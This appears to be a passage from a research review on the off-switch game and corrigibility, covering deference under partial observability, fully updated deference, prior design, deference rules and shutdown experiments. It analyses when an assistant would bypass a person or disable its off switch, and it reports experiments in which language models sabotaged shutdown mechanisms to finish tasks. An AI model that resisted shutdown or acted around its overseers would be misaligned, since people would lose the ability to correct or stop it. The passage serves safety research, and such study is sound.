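The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a perfectly rational person, a single round, free feedback, a shared reward, and rules that both players know.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth:

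| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees, which gives an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers on modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So the best strategy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, even though nobody has made a mistake and the prior is correct.

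In this example, the assistant could fix the problem by telling the person which type of code it had. The person would then run only compatible code, for an average reward of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which it always defers. But a limited increase in communication can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the person more information. In a version of the example with three operating systems, letting the person see the full version number raises the average reward from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

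Assistants built on language models may read long documents or run programs that the person never sees. Even a perfect prior over preferences would not guarantee that these assistants defer unless they can tell the person what they found in a form the person can use.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The best-known objection to the off-switch argument is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

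The objection is that the assistant defers only because the person knows something it doesn't. An assistant that keeps observing people will eventually learn all it can about their preferences. It then learns nothing new from the person's decision to switch it off, and if the person sometimes errs, obeying can lead to a worse outcome. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't give the assistant a reason to defer, because it will choose whatever is best on average across the remaining possibilities.

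An assistant that foresees this may stop deferring much earlier. In the example with a 60% chance of a good outcome and a person who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 3.4 points. If the assistant could instead disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action was good, and act only if it was, that would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. It would therefore do this if finding out reduced its payoff by less than 2.6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person's decision as the only source of information, but they note that other sources could give the robot an incentive to disable the switch and learn from those.

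One reply is that an assistant that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer, because it would resist being switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake by the person's own standards. On this view, the danger comes from a prior that excludes the true preferences or a wrong model of how people behave, and a better prior would remove it. The reply is sound if the assistant has such a prior, but many people want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that fills the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine could learn the colour perfectly, but its prior excludes the possibility that people don't want paperclips.

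Another reply is that complete knowledge is a long way off. People meet new situations and change their minds, so an assistant that models them well will keep some uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of what someone wants could choose a disastrous action because it lacked a fact the person knew. These are good reasons for a well-calibrated assistant to keep deferring in practice, but they offer little protection against a language model that becomes certain after three remarks.

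A third reply is that the objection demands something impossible, because a Bayesian assistant can't learn from evidence and also remain permanently unsure. If so, an assistant that should accept being switched off even when it is certain needs a reason to defer other than uncertainty.

### Reserving probability for preferences not on the list

The simplest remedy for an incomplete hypothesis set is to keep some probability for "something else". Suppose every preference on the list makes the action worth +10, and the assistant assumes that it would be worth −50 under an unlisted one. The amount of probability it must reserve to keep deferring depends on how often it expects the person to err:

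| Person's error rate | Probability to reserve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 7.9% |

Small reserves are enough in this example because the possible harm is large. If the unlisted preference made the action worth only −10, the assistant would have to reserve 10% probability for that preference when the person errs 10% of the time. Someone therefore has to decide how harmful the action could be under an unlisted preference, which is hard without knowing what the preference is.

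The probability reserved for "something else" must also stay large enough as the assistant updates. Suppose it starts at 5%, and each ordinary remark is half as probable under "something else" as under the listed preferences. After two remarks it falls to 1.3%, and the assistant stops deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time, even though the person has said nothing to rule out an unlisted preference. The 2024 version of GOOD had to set this kind of likelihood for its Unspecified Goal. The robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* estimates how much its list leaves out, but then divides all the probability among the listed goals.

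### Widening the prior

If the prior covers a complete list but is overconfident, the correction is instead to make its probabilities less extreme. Suppose that when a language model assigns 99%, the right figure is usually 99% but sometimes 60%. Deferring loses 0.54 points in the first kind of case and gains 17.4 in the second. If more than about 3% of these cases are really 60% cases, deferring is worthwhile whenever the model assigns 99%. A developer could estimate that share by checking how often the model's confident guesses are wrong.

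Widening the prior can make the assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Additional uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In the example here, an assistant that assigns the good outcome a probability below 0.36 will switch itself off instead of proposing an action.

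The assistant's model of human error needs the same care. An assistant that thinks people err 30% of the time will defer only when the probability it assigns to a good outcome is between about 0.68 and 0.92. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends only on five summary statistics. In principle, a developer could check these five numbers instead of the whole distribution.

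### Making deference a rule

The remaining option is to require deference whatever the assistant believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five separate scores, for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi weights the scores so that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down unprompted, so the assistant waits even if it is certain the person will make a mistake. When the assistant has to learn the scores from data, Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning.

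Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With ordinary numerical scores, a valuable enough task can outweigh any fixed penalty for disobedience. If the penalty for ignoring the instruction is 100 points, an assistant will still ignore it for a task worth 150. Absolute priority rules out this trade. The priority applies only once the person has given the instruction, so the assistant has no reason to shut down without it.

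These rules make deference independent of the language model's prior, but they rely more on the person. Nayebi proves that accepting human control doesn't by itself make an assistant beneficial. The guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant person, who stops the assistant whenever stopping has the higher expected value. Zheng and colleagues found acceptance rates of 76% for good actions and 52% for bad ones after clarifying questions. If people allowed actions at those rates, deferring in the example with a 60% chance of a good outcome would have an expected value of 0.6 × 0.76 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.52 × 50 = −5.84. An assistant that maximised expected value would do nothing, while one that followed the rule would still propose the action. People would presumably check more carefully with so much at stake, but the rule can't ensure that they do.

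A rule to obey can also be temporary. Milli and colleagues tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model of the person could explain them. If the model often failed, the robot concluded that the model was probably missing a feature and kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. An assistant that gets its guesses about a person from a language model could do something similar by counting how often the person's corrections fit none of the guesses. The check would miss a wrong guess that happened to explain the corrections.

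*The Oversight Game* (2025) takes an intermediate approach in which the assistant learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. The assistant's deference depends on whether the training rewards made asking worthwhile in the right situations, not on uncertainty about preferences.

A rule requiring approval seems safest for actions that are hard to undo, because a language model's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check. Constant requests for approval of small, reversible decisions would waste people's time and might make them less careful, so in those cases it makes more sense to weigh the expected value of asking.

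### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have let a preference-inference system built on a language model choose between deferring and preventing its own shutdown. REVOIR decides whether to ask a question and GOOD can request confirmation, but neither has had the option of disabling an off switch. The simulations by Benavoli and colleagues combine learning from choices with deciding whether to defer, but they use a statistical model of preferences and simulated people.

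Researchers have tested shutdown in language models that don't keep explicit beliefs about a person. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models were warned that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than in the user's message. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that a written instruction to defer is weaker than the absolute priority in Nayebi's proof.

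*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) used a much simpler test, where a very small model chose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has a goal of preserving itself. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions (a trajectory) into a shutdown evaluation, which could make such tests easier to build.

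None of these experiments tests the off-switch argument, because they don't measure what the model believes about the person's preferences or vary how sure it is. A direct test could give a system like REVOIR a working off switch and a way to bypass it, then change only the prior. If the theory describes the system correctly, the system should defer when it is 60% sure and bypass the person when it is 99% sure, or whenever the harmful possibility is missing from its list.
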